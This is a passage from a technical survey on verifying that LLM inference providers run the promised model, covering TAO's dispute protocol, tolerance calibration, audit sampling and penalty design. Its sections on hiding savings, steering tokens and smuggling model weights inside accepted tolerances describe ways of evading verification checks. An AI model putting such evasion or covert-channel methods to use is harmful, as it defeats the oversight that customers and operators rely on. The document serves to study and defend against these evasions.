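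Higham and Mary call their assumptions "clearly not always realistic", because a rounding error can depend on earlier ones. The 99.93% probability also applies only to a single product of rounding factors. For a sum of n terms, their theorem multiplies the chance of failure by n. With 4,096 terms and λ = 4, the result exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Other analyses avoid this multiplication for a single sum, but a matrix product contains millions of sums, and TAO rejects a provider if any one entry is out of bounds. Setting λ to 8 would double the bound. By Higham and Mary's theorem, the bound would then hold for every entry in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, with a failure probability below 0.2%.

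Other operators, such as softmax, need bounds for several steps. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by subtracting the largest score, taking exponentials and dividing each by their sum. For each step, TAO adds the new rounding error to the error from earlier steps. Yao and colleagues wrote error-bound templates for 36 common operators, using the maximum errors that NVIDIA states for its library functions. They don't carry the bounds from one operator to the next, because the accumulated bound would be too large to be useful in a deep network.

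The bounds assume that the hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the matrix units on NVIDIA GPUs do not follow the standard internally, and that modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run matrix products labelled FP32 in the TF32 format. TF32 keeps only 10 mantissa bits of each input, which makes the error of a single rounding up to 8,192 times larger. Yao and colleagues turned TF32 off and ran every model in FP32. A service that uses bf16 would need its own bounds and measurements.

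### Thresholds measured on real GPUs

The model's owner sets the measured tolerances by running a calibration once, before the service starts. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs entry by entry, making 300 comparisons. They recorded the absolute and relative differences at a series of percentiles (1, 5, 10 and so on up to 95, then 99 and 100). The threshold at each percentile is three times the largest value found in any comparison.

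Suppose the median difference for an operator never exceeds 10⁻⁶ during calibration and the 99th percentile never exceeds 10⁻⁵. The thresholds are then 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. A provider whose output has a median difference of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a 99th percentile of 2 × 10⁻⁵ fails at the median, even if no entry is unusually far off. Using the whole distribution lets the test detect many small shifts as well as a few large ones. The test also works when the number of entries in an operator's output varies with input length.

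These thresholds are much tighter than the mathematical bounds. For Qwen3-8B, most measured differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but for the image classifier ResNet-152, both were around 10⁻⁵.

To check whether 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues tracked the median as they added inputs. It drifted by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs for at least 90% of operators. But the thresholds depend on the maximum, which a single unusual input can raise, so the factor of 3 has to cover any higher values the 50 inputs missed. In a separate test on 1,000 honest inputs, the procedure raised no disputes against any of three models. The true rate of false disputes could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would be many if someone rechecked every request to a busy service.

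The owner publishes the thresholds together with the commitment to the model. An owner who also serves the model would gain from loose thresholds, so users have to rely on someone with the same GPUs to repeat the calibration.

### Commit, run, narrow, judge

In the first of TAO's four phases, the owner traces the model into a graph of operators in a fixed order and commits to the weights, the graph and the thresholds. A coordinator records these commitments, enforces deadlines and holds the parties' deposits. The prototype uses a smart contract on an Ethereum test network as the coordinator, but a trusted company could do this job.

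In the second phase, the provider runs the model and posts a hash of the model's commitments, the input, the output and details such as the GPU type and kernel versions. The result becomes final if nobody objects within the challenge period.

A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the output differs by more than the thresholds allow, which starts the third phase. The provider splits the operators into N consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first one where the difference at any percentile exceeds the threshold for that percentile. The provider then splits that slice, and the process repeats until one operator is left.

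For example, with eight operators and N = 2, if the largest ratios for the two halves are 0.4 and 9, the challenger picks operators 5 to 8. If operators 5 and 6 together give 7, the challenger picks those next. If operator 5 then gives 0.3 and operator 6 gives 8, the dispute is about operator 6. Rounding differences in operators 1 to 5 don't stop the search because they stay below their thresholds.

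By picking a slice, the challenger accepts the provider's earlier slices and the numbers that enter the chosen one. By the fourth phase, both sides have therefore agreed on the operator and its inputs, and only its output is in dispute. The challenger can have it judged in two ways:

- **By the mathematical bound.** If any entry differs from the challenger's own result by more than the bound, the challenger demands a cryptographic proof that the provider's output lies within the bound of a reference calculation. The provider loses if it cannot supply one.
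- **By a committee.** If the output is within the bound, the challenger asks for a vote. Each member reruns the operator on the agreed inputs and compares the result with the measured thresholds, and the majority decides.

The error bound limits how far a computed result can be from the exact one, but the mathematical check compares two computed results. Two honestly computed results could in principle lie on opposite sides of the exact value and differ by up to twice the bound. This hardly matters for language models, because measured differences are hundreds of times smaller.

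### Starting each comparison from the same numbers

Fixing the inputs of the disputed operator keeps differences between honest machines from accumulating. Suppose a model is a chain of 1,000 operators, each of which passes on the differences it receives and adds at most one unit of its own. Two honest machines could end up 1,000 units apart, and a tolerance that wide would let a provider change a single operator's output by hundreds of units. In TAO, whoever judges the disputed operator starts from the provider's own inputs to it, so honest results differ by at most one unit and a change of 50 units is obvious.

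Differences between real GPUs don't grow this steadily. They stayed roughly level across the layers of the three models that Yao and colleagues examined, apart from spikes at particular operators. Even so, a comparison of complete runs would need a tolerance that covers the differences inherited from earlier operators. TAO's thresholds include some of these differences because the calibration ran the whole model on every GPU. So when the committee checks one operator with fixed inputs, the thresholds are looser than that operator's rounding requires, even before the factor of 3 is applied.

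When the challenger restarts from the provider's numbers, it accepts every earlier output within its threshold, so a provider can deviate a little at each operator and nobody adds up the deviations. Das and colleagues rule this out by working backwards from the final answer to set their tolerances. TAO has no comparable theorem about the final answer and relies on simulated attacks to argue that small deviations rarely add up to a changed reply.

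### What the committee has to be trusted with

For Qwen3-8B, the mathematical bound is typically 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured thresholds. According to Yao and colleagues, secretly swapping or quantizing the model usually produces deviations far outside even the looser bound, so the proof is enough to reject the result without a vote. Only the committee can reject a deviation within the mathematical bound, so the verdict in those cases is reliable only if most of the committee is honest.

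This is a stronger assumption than the one behind exact refereed delegation, which needs only one honest party. If each member of a committee of seven independently has a 20% chance of being dishonest, all seven are dishonest about once in 78,000 draws, but at least four are dishonest 3.3% of the time. With 21 members, a dishonest majority still occurs about 0.1% of the time.

Honest providers also depend on the assumption. An honest output normally passes the mathematical check, so a malicious challenger would take the case to the committee, where a dishonest majority could convict the provider. In the exact search game, by contrast, an honest provider never loses.

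An honest committee's vote can be unpredictable in borderline cases, because closeness isn't transitive. Suppose the error is a single number, measured in units of the largest difference seen between honest machines, so that the threshold is three units. If the provider's result is d units from an honest challenger's, it is between d − 1 and d + 1 units from an honest committee member's. Every honest member therefore accepts the result when d is below 2 and rejects it when d is above 4. Between 2 and 4, the vote can depend on the members' GPUs, much as either verdict is allowed between Δ₀ and Δ. A careful challenger would wait for a difference of more than 4 units before risking a deposit.

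### What it costs

The provider keeps its ordinary kernels but must fix the random seeds and switch on the deterministic settings in PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries. These settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3% on 100 text samples. RepOps roughly doubled the running time of a model of the same size, also in FP32. TAO avoids nearly all of that slowdown, but it needs calibration and, for subtle deviations, a trustworthy committee.

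Disputes take more work. The table gives the results for N = 2. The challenger's computation is measured in forward passes, and the fees are measured in simple Ethereum payments, each of which uses 21,000 gas (the network's unit of cost).

| Model | Rounds | Challenger's computation | Fees per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 94 |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 94 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 99 |
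| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 103 |

Recomputing half of the remaining operators in every round would add up to about one pass (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). The figures vary because some operators need far more computation than others. They don't include the complete run that the challenger needed to notice the problem, so a successful challenge takes about 1.4 to 2.2 passes in total. Splitting the remaining operators into more slices shortens the search. For BERT-large, 12 slices cut it from 11 rounds to about three, and Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices.

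Posting an undisputed result costs as much as 11 simple payments, compared with three in Agatha. That would be too much for a single chatbot reply, though a trusted coordinator would avoid the fee.

### Longer replies and new hardware

In the experiments, Qwen3-8B predicted only the next token of a text. For complete replies, Yao and colleagues propose searching first for the token and then for the operator, as in refereed delegation. For a reply of 2,048 tokens, the token search would add 11 rounds to the 13 in the table.

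Two honest machines may choose different tokens when logits are nearly tied. Yao and colleagues suggest a tie-break rule that the owner commits to in advance. If several tokens have logits within a set margin, both machines pick the alphabetically first one or choose using a seed derived from public data.

Treating tokens as tied when their logits differ by less than a set margin makes disagreements rarer but does not eliminate them, because two machines can measure gaps on opposite sides of the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and "rug" has the highest logit, followed by "mat". One machine measures a gap of 0.0099, treats the tokens as tied and picks "mat". The other measures 0.0101 and picks "rug". The parties could avoid this by accepting the provider's token whenever its logit is close enough to the highest, and continuing from that token. However, the provider would then be free to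 choose among nearly tied tokens.

Each new GPU, kernel or library version can also push honest results outside the thresholds. Yao and colleagues call this calibration churn and recommend approving a list of configurations and measuring each one. An honest provider who installs a new GPU before the owner has measured it risks disputes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that some of TAO's developers co-wrote, still lists the choice among optimistic methods as an open research question. It compares the methods by their overhead relative to unverified inference.

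## What can be hidden inside the tolerance

A check with a tolerance guarantees less than an exact one. Let F(x) be the verifier's own result for the input x, y the provider's result, d the distance between them and τ the tolerance. The check accepts every result in the set

A(x) = {y : d(y, F(x)) ≤ τ}.

An exact check is sound if any y other than F(x) fails with high probability, whereas a check with a tolerance only has to fail, with high probability, any y outside the accepted set A(x). Passing the second kind of check shows that a provider's result lies in A(x), so we need to know which harmful results, if any, A(x) also contains.

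The set A(x) of accepted results can be enormous. If a layer outputs 4,096 activations in bf16 and the verifier allows each to differ from its own value by at most one step, A(x) contains 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ results, a number with 1,955 digits. An honest provider returns the one its rounding produces, regardless of how it affects the reply, but a dishonest provider can search for one that saves computation, changes the reply or carries a hidden message.

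### Savings that look like rounding

Compressing a model adds small errors to its activations that can look like the differences between honest runs on different machines. In the DiFR tests, a compressed cache had the same average score as an honest run on an A100. How much the two overlap depends on where in the computation the verifier compares values. Song simulated a provider who ran Qwen3-0.6B with its weights in FP8. When Song checked each matrix product separately, starting from the provider's own inputs, every quantized product exceeded the tolerance, typically by a factor of 55 to 312. These products make up 68% of the computation, but a check of whole layers flagged only 3.3% of it.

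A tolerance for a whole layer has to allow for the rounding error of every operation in it and for the way later operations magnify that error. Song calculated such a worst-case limit for the same model. Its median was about 7 × 10⁸⁷ times the size of the layer's own contribution, so any result would pass.

A provider can skip some computation and stay within the tolerance even if the verifier checks every operation. In attention, each token's result is a weighted average over all earlier tokens, and in a long text most of the weights are tiny. Leaving out a token with a weight of 0.0001 can change the average by less than rounding does, so any tolerance wide enough to allow the rounding also allows the omission.

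To measure how much computation a provider could save this way, Song took Qwen3-4B's true attention weights on a physics book and on Python source code, and dropped the smallest ones until the output had changed by half the permitted error. The table gives the share of all computation saved during decode.

| Tokens of context | Attention's share of the computation | Saving if the verifier checks the output | Saving if it also checks the softmax total |
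|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 25% | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 | 57% | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 | 73% | 52–55% | 33–37% |

The kernel turns scores into weights by dividing by a sum, the softmax total. Dropping tokens makes this total smaller, so recording it cuts the possible saving by a third to a half. This requires one extra number per token and attention head.

These are upper limits for decode. A real provider would have to guess which weights are small without first calculating them all, and Song did not test how well a provider could do this. FlashProve-Next requires each provider to publish how much it could save this way at each context length, but does not try to prevent the saving. The customer would pay for computation that nobody did, although the error in each operation's result would be no larger than rounding could cause.

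### Changes chosen to alter the answer

A change of a given size does more when somebody chooses it. Suppose a gap in logits separates a model's two leading tokens, and an error eᵢ in activation i moves that gap by gᵢeᵢ. The total movement is

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ.

If 4,096 activations have similar sensitivities gᵢ and their errors have random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about √4,096 = 64 times one term. If a provider instead chooses the signs so that every error widens the gap, or every error narrows it, the total is about 4,096 times one term. The same tolerance therefore lets the provider move the gap about 64 times as far as random errors typically would.

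Because TAO has no theorem about the final answer, Yao and colleagues tested whether aimed changes could defeat it.

Their simulated provider knew the model, the input, the thresholds and the dispute rules. It could alter the outputs of the model's operators but not the weights. For each input, the researchers ranked the possible answers by how far they trailed the model's top answer, divided the ranking into fifths and drew one target at random from each. An optimization algorithm then adjusted the changes step by step to raise the target above the top answer, cutting them back after each step to what the check allowed.

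The tests against the measured thresholds used 250 inputs with five targets each, or 1,250 attempts per model. The tests against TAO's looser mathematical bounds used 2,500 attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the rate for the most vulnerable fifth in brackets.

| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic bounds | Deterministic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 30.6% (58.6%) |
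| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1.5% (2.4%) | 9.1% (12.6%) |

On BERT-large, a text classifier, nearly a third of attempts to change the answer succeeded within the deterministic bounds. The probabilistic bounds, which TAO uses, stopped every attempt on BERT-large but missed 38 of 2,500 on Qwen3-8B. In those 38 cases, the user would depend on TAO's committee. Halving the probabilistic bounds reduced the number of successful attempts, but not to zero.

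No attempt succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues made the thresholds three times as wide.

### Reading a result of zero

The limit of about 3/n after n tests without a false rejection also applies to attacks. At 95% confidence, the 1,250 failed attempts are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 0.24%, just as TAO's 1,000 honest runs without a dispute are consistent with a false-dispute rate of up to 0.3%.

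Both limits assume independent trials. The 1,250 attempts used only 250 inputs, and five attempts on one input may well succeed or fail together. In the worst case there are only 250 independent trials, and the limit rises to 1.2%. A per-attempt rate can also understate the risk for a long reply. If the true rate were 0.24%, a provider who tried one target at each of 500 positions would succeed at least once 70% of the time.

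The choice of targets matters more than the sample size. On Qwen3-8B, the permitted changes closed an average of 4.2% of the gap, or 0.77 logits, for targets in the nearest fifth of the vocabulary. The average gap was therefore about 18 logits, and at temperature 1 a token that far behind is tens of millions of times less likely than the most likely token. A gap this large is expected because the nearest fifth holds about 30,000 tokens, few of which could plausibly come next.

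The tests are good evidence that a provider cannot force an arbitrary word into a reply, but much weaker evidence about a choice between two plausible words. A token with a probability of 60% leads one with 30% by ln 2, or 0.69 logits, so a movement of 0.77 logits is enough to close the gap. With the thresholds three times as wide, the average movement was 2.05 logits, enough to overcome odds of nearly eight to one. Yao and colleagues did not report results for close rivals, so nobody knows whether such movements are possible there, but a provider who wants to turn "approve" into "reject" would look for that kind of case. BERT-large seems safer, because its permitted changes moved the gap by only 0.02 at the original thresholds.

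### When honest noise is as large as the attack

Yao's team ran every model in FP32, while most services use bf16. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Their system, AFTUNE, lets customers audit a model whose weights they cannot see. The provider commits to the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer later picks a block, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's side recomputes it. The environment accepts the recorded values if the relative difference from the recomputed values is small enough.

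For several models and block sizes, the team measured how much an honest recomputation differs from the recorded activations, and calculated how large a deliberate change would have to be to alter the model's output. In bf16, many of the changes that would alter the output were about the same size as the honest differences or smaller. A threshold low enough to catch these changes would also reject honest providers. In FP32, the honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest output-altering change in every configuration.

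A harmful change can be smaller in a late layer than in an early one, because fewer operations separate it from the output. Larger blocks leave a cheater fewer boundaries to choose from, which raises the size of the smallest harmful change. But they also make the verifier recompute a longer stretch, so more rounding error builds up.

Jin and colleagues reply that such an attack would be hard to carry out during normal service because the provider would have to solve an optimization problem for each request, running repeated backward passes through the model while the customer waits. They call this a practical mitigation rather than a guarantee and recommend FP32 as the minimum precision for verified inference.

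The argument about time is reasonable for a live conversation but weak for batch jobs, where the customer expects results hours later, and for prompts the provider knows in advance, such as public benchmark questions. The recommended remedy would also be expensive for services that now run in bf16.

Tampering with the weights during fine-tuning was easier to distinguish from noise, because planting a backdoor or forcing a particular output required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the recomputation error, even in bf16.

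A later attack study, *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found that when a model is split among several parties, deviations no larger than ordinary hardware variation can ruin its output. It also found that existing checks often miss these deviations or blame an honest party.

A verifier can leave less room for hidden changes by limiting the total deviation as well as each individual one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for training that protects the privacy of the people in the data. An untrusted GPU calculates the weight updates, and a trusted processor recomputes a random sample of them. The processor classifies each discrepancy as ordinary, ambiguous, or too large for an honest machine. It rejects any that are too large and adds the others to a running total with a fixed limit.

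A ledger could work for inference as well. Suppose honest discrepancies average a tenth of the tolerance, and the ledger allows an average of twice that over 1,000 checks. A provider who used the full tolerance on every check would exhaust the allowance after 200 checks. One who altered a single important reply would use very little of it, so a ledger is better at catching persistent cheating than targeted cheating.

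### Information carried by the choice of token

An attacker who has broken into a company's inference servers may want to steal the model's weights. The servers have to send out large amounts of text to serve users, and the attacker can hide data in that text by choosing among words that would all look natural. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* aims to limit how much data can leave this way.

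If a check would accept k different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry log₂ k hidden bits. With ordinary sampling, any plausible token is acceptable, so the text can carry almost as many bits as its randomness allows. The defence uses shared-seed sampling, as Token-DiFR does. The company logs every request, reply and seed, and an isolated server repeats the sampling for a secret random selection of replies. The seed usually leaves only one correct token, so the thief has a choice only where numerical differences in honest computation could have changed which token was sampled.

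The amount of data a reply can hide depends heavily on which mismatches the verifier accepts. If it accepts any reply with up to 1% mismatched tokens, each mismatch could be any of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary and carry 17 bits, which averages 0.17 bits per token of text. If it accepts a mismatched token only when that token scored almost as high as the top one, and 1% of positions have two acceptable tokens, each of those positions carries one bit, which averages 0.01 bits per token.

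With a rule of the second kind, the channel in Qwen3-30B-A3B shrank to less than 0.5% of its full capacity, so a theft that would have taken one day takes more than 200 days. The rate of false alarms is below 1% according to the paper's abstract and 0.01% according to its introduction. The limit holds for any way of encoding the data, because it depends only on how many replies the check accepts. It assumes that the thief has no other way to send data out, cannot alter the log and cannot predict which replies the server will check. A thief who ignores the limit can send data faster but risks detection.

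Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that a limit calibrated on ordinary traffic is weaker on unusual prompts, where the slowdown falls from about 200-fold to between 60-fold and 118-fold. Kezins concluded that thresholds should adapt to the input.

Song's FlashProve-Next has the same problem, because its sampling rule must accept any token that an honest server might have picked. In a test with 4,096 tokens and a logit error of up to 0.1, a simple version of the rule with one threshold for the whole vocabulary accepted an average of 676 tokens per position. A version that checks whether each token could have qualified accepted 2.6. At those averages, a server's choice among the accepted tokens could carry at most 9.4 bits per token under the simple rule and 1.4 under the other.

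A provider who holds the sampling key can also use the choice left within the tolerance to nudge replies in its preferred direction. Song leaves this outside the guarantee because it saves no computation, but requires the provider to publish how large the effect can be. At temperature 1, a token's relative weight is uncertain by about 8% to 24% with bf16 logits and about 0.25% with FP32 logits, so FlashProve-Next requires the server to sample from FP32 logits. The uncertainty grows as the temperature falls, and with FP32 logits it reaches about 1% at temperature 0.2.

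### Why one tolerance does not fit every input

With weights 1 and −1, the weighted sum of the activations 100.3 and 100 is exactly 0.3. A machine that stores activations in bf16 and adds in FP32 rounds 100.3 to 100.5, the nearest bf16 value, and gets 0.5, an error of 67%. If both weights are 1, the same rounding turns 200.3 into 200.5, an error of 0.1%.

A relative tolerance of 1% would reject the honest machine in the first case. A 70% tolerance would accept it, but would let a provider return 340 instead of 200.3 in the second case. A fixed absolute tolerance of 0.25 would work for both sums but fail for activations ten times as large, whose rounding errors can reach 2.

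Song proves the point in general. In a matrix product with bf16 inputs, the error in each output can come to

2⁻⁸ × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

so for any fixed relative tolerance, some input makes the terms cancel and pushes an honest machine over the limit. Fixed rules based on the overall size of a layer's output and of its change fail as well, because honest errors on some inputs exceed whatever they allow.

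The alternative is to calculate the tolerance from each input. In the example above, the formula gives 2⁻⁸ × 200.3 = 0.78 for both sums, which covers the honest error of 0.2 and rejects 340. FlashProve-Next does this for every sampled operation. The proof calculates a limit rᵢ for each output i from the actual inputs and the committed rounding errors, which Song calls a rounding contract. The provider's value must be within rᵢ of the reference value. A public ceiling on the contracts prevents a provider from committing to a needlessly loose one.

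TAO's mathematical bounds also depend on the input, but they are hundreds of times wider than the differences Yao and colleagues measured in FP32 language models. In bf16, however, most of the error comes from storing the result, and this error alone can reach the limit. Song checked 392,928 blocks of honest computation from two small models. The largest errors reached 99% of the limit, and none exceeded it. The limits, typically between 0.4% and 2.9% of the value, therefore cannot shrink much.

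A tolerance that adapts to the input protects honest providers better, but it can still accept harmful results. Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes can fit within bf16 noise, and Song's limits must be wide enough to accept that noise. So Song does not claim to stop a provider who does all the computation and then tampers slightly with the result. Exact matching would rule out such changes, but it would require fixing or recording the conditions of each run.

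### Prompts that make an honest provider fail

A fixed tolerance also lets customers harm an honest provider. A customer may find a prompt on which honest machines differ more than they did on any calibration input, so an honest provider can fail the check. If a provider that fails loses its deposit or its place in a network, its competitors have a reason to search for such prompts.

Song constructs an extreme case for attention with 1,025 entries. One has the highest score and a value of zero. The other 1,024 have values of 2⁶⁰ and scores so low that their exponentials fall below the smallest number FP32 can represent. A correct GPU kernel rounds those exponentials to zero and returns exactly 0, while the true answer is about 2⁻⁸¹. That difference far exceeds a purely relative error limit, so an honest provider would fail the check. FlashProve-Next adds a small absolute allowance for this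 effect.

An honest provider can fail on ordinary prompts too, if its software does not behave as the calibration assumed. PyTorch, the standard software for running neural networks, by default lets the GPU keep some partial sums in bf16 when it splits a long sum, but Song's contract assumed FP32. During prefill on Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of the 3,024 rows checked in two kinds of matrix product exceeded the limit, by a factor of up to 31. On a small Llama model the factor reached 39. Song then required FP32 partial sums. A contract that allowed for bf16 would have been an estimated 5 to 40 times looser.

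For a closed model, proof failures also leak information. FlashProve-Next is meant to reveal nothing about the provider's activations, but whether an honest provider can produce a proof depends on those activations. If one reply in a million fails for numerical reasons, a customer who sends a million requests can learn something about the hidden computation from which ones fail. Results can also depend on batch size, so a failure could reveal something about other customers' traffic. Reporting the failure as an outage would leak the same information.

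Song therefore aims for no numerical failures, and proves that none can occur as long as the GPU software meets its contract. If the software breaks the contract on a live request, the provider has to disclose the incident and withdraw or repair the configuration, which limits the leak to requests made before then.

A verifier that has the weights can protect honest providers more simply by repeating a request that failed the check, on the provider's type of GPU and under the recorded conditions, before accusing anyone. An honest result should then match bit for bit, even if the prompt is unusual.

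## Who checks, how often, and what a cheater loses

Rechecking every reply, even with a fast prefill pass, would take a fifth to a third as much GPU time as serving it. Verifiers therefore check a random sample and rely on the risk of detection to deter cheating on the rest. This works only if the sample is large enough, cheating costs more than it saves, and someone has a reason to check.

### How many requests to check

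Suppose a provider mishandles a share p of its requests, and a verifier checks k requests chosen at random. Each checked request is honest with probability 1 − p, so all of them are honest with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The verifier finds at least one bad request with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the provider misreports 0.1% of its requests and the verifier checks 3,200, then P = 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96. The total number of requests barely affects P when it is much larger than the number checked, so 3,200 checks work as well for a service with a billion requests as for one with a million.

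The formula assumes that a check always recognises a bad request, but a check with a tolerance may miss one. If it notices a bad request with probability b, then

P = 1 − (1 − pb)ᵏ.

With b = 0.5, the same 3,200 checks catch the provider with a probability of about 0.80. For a 95% chance, the verifier needs roughly 3/(pb) checks:

| Share of bad requests | Check always notices | Notices half | Notices 1% |
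|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 300,000 |

The same arithmetic works against honest providers. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests, 3,200 checks of an honest provider will flag at least one request 96% of the time. A verifier who checks this often has to confirm each failure with an exact repeat, or act only when there are more failures than false rejections would explain.

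Cankaya estimates the computing power for such an audit. The sample is 50 batches of 64 requests, each with 6,000 tokens, the average length in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. A forward pass takes about two operations per token for each active parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters, the audit takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

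about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind OpenRouter's daily traffic. Three large server CPUs could do this in a day. A pessimistic case with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens would need 275 CPUs running at peak speed, or about 460 at the 60% of peak assumed for the smaller case. Emulating a GPU's rounding would multiply these numbers by at least ten.

The 96% figure also assumes that the provider spreads its cheating over all batches. If it instead runs one whole batch in every 1,000 on a cheaper model, the 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches, so the probability of catching it is 4.9%. Taking each request from a different batch would solve this, but for an exact check of ordinary kernels, the verifier would then have to recreate 3,200 batches instead of 50.

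### Keeping the sample secret

The provider must commit to its replies and fingerprints before it learns which ones the verifier will check, as with the layers of a committed trace. The log of commitments must also be complete, because the verifier cannot select a request that the provider left out. If every customer receives a commitment with the reply, an auditor can check some of these commitments against the log.

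Jin and colleagues consider audits on the provider's own premises while a long job is still running. The provider can see how often the auditor runs a check, and may see which parts of the job it concerns, and can then cheat where checks seem less likely. They recommend checking only after the provider has submitted all its commitments. An auditor who cannot wait should change the sampling strategy often.

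Random sampling is poor at finding rare cheating. If a provider alters one reply in a million, a sample of 3,200 has a 0.32% chance of including it. The verifier can do better by guessing which replies or steps an attacker would choose. In one of Jin's examples, a provider secretly replaces a tenth of a customer's training data. Checking a random 20% of the training computation has a 35.9% chance of detecting this, while checking only 10% of the parts that read the training data has a 97.8% chance. The verifier must keep this preference secret, or the provider will cheat somewhere else.

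### How large a penalty has to be

In TAO, the provider and any challenger both put down deposits, and the loser of a dispute forfeits an amount S. Yao and colleagues calculate how large S must be to make honesty more profitable than cheating.

Let R be the fee for a reply, C the cost of computing it with the agreed model and C′ the cost with a cheaper one. Let d be the probability that the system detects and punishes a cheat, and f the probability that it wrongly punishes an honest provider. The average profits are

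honest: R − C − f·S

cheating: R − C′ − d·S,

so honesty pays better if

S > (C − C′) / (d − f).

To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by d − f, where d is the share of cheating that the system detects and f is the share of honest runs that it wrongly punishes. If d is 5% and f is zero, the penalty must exceed 20 times the saving. If f is 1%, it must exceed 25 times the saving. Suppose a reply costs 1 cent to compute with the agreed model and 0.2 cents with a smaller one. Cheating then saves 0.8 cents, so the penalty must exceed 16 cents in the first case and 20 cents in the second. If f were as high as d, no penalty would work, because honest providers would lose their deposits as often as cheats.

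Here f is a share of all honest runs, including unchecked ones. If the system checks 5% of runs and makes a mistake in 1% of these, f is 0.05% and the factor is 20.2.

Honest providers must also be able to afford mistaken penalties. With a penalty of 20 cents and f = 1%, an honest provider loses an average of 0.2 cents per reply, a fifth of its computing cost, and has to charge more to cover the loss.

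A provider can lose only what it has deposited. If one 20-cent deposit covered 1,000 replies that could still be challenged, a provider could save $8 by cheating on all of them and lose only 20 cents. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of replies that could still be challenged, so a long challenge period ties up a lot of money.

Yao and colleagues treat targeted cheating separately. They assume that finding a change that alters the answer but stays within the tolerance costs far more than the fee for the reply, so nobody would try it. They don't account for what the altered answer is worth to the provider or to someone paying for the change. If changing one reply earned $10,000 and the chance of detection were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to deter it.

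### Why nobody may want to check

In TAO, challenges come partly from volunteers who hope to win a share of the penalty. If checking a reply costs 1 cent and catching a cheat earns $1, checking is profitable only when more than one reply in 100 is wrong. If the penalties deter nearly all cheating, the volunteers lose money and stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. This is the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame it for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily derailed the Bitcoin network, whose members receive no direct payment for checking each other's work.

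*It Takes Two* (2024) proves that if verifiers only report whether a result passes, no payment scheme can have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the provider and the verifiers are all honest. In such an equilibrium, each party always does the same thing, and none gains by changing course alone. In the equilibrium for opML, the optimistic system for language models, the provider cheats and the verifiers check, each with a constant probability. In the example above, the provider would cheat on 1% of replies, just often enough for the verifiers to break even.

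Verifiers may skip checks even when cheating is frequent. In the experiments in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which concerns training, verifiers could still profit from checking fewer stages than the rules required when a substantial share of providers cheated. Paying a fee for every check does not solve the problem, because a verifier can collect the fee and report that everything is fine without looking.

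TrueBit plants errors to guarantee that checkers have something to find. The provider prepares a correct and an incorrect solution for every task and publishes the incorrect one when the rules require it. Because this happens only about once in 1,000 tasks, the jackpot for reporting a planted error must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check, or $10 if a check costs 1 cent.

Users pay for the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. The jackpot shrinks quickly when several people report the same error, and verifiers may want extra pay because their income is irregular. Refereed delegation adds only about 100% for its second provider.

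*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) describes a replacement for the jackpots. Each party mixes a private secret into snapshots of its computation, builds a Merkle tree over them and opens a random snapshot. The secret prevents anyone from passing off a copy of someone else's tree as their own work, so the system can tell who did the computation.

### Paying for a second answer

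Random audits avoid the dilemma if the auditor is paid to answer the request rather than to judge another server's answer. In *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024), a randomly selected server answers a request, and with probability q the system sends the same request to a second server. The user compares hashes of the two answers. If they match, both servers receive the normal fee R. If not, the whole network votes on who cheated, and the dishonest server loses S.

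A server that computes nothing saves at most the cost C. If a share r of the servers would collude with it, an honest second server exposes it with probability q(1 − r), and it then loses both the fee and the penalty. Honesty therefore pays better if

q > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

With a fee of 1.2C, a penalty of 100C and 10% of servers colluding, the system needs to repeat 1.1% of requests. If the penalty is 10C instead, it needs to repeat 9.9%.

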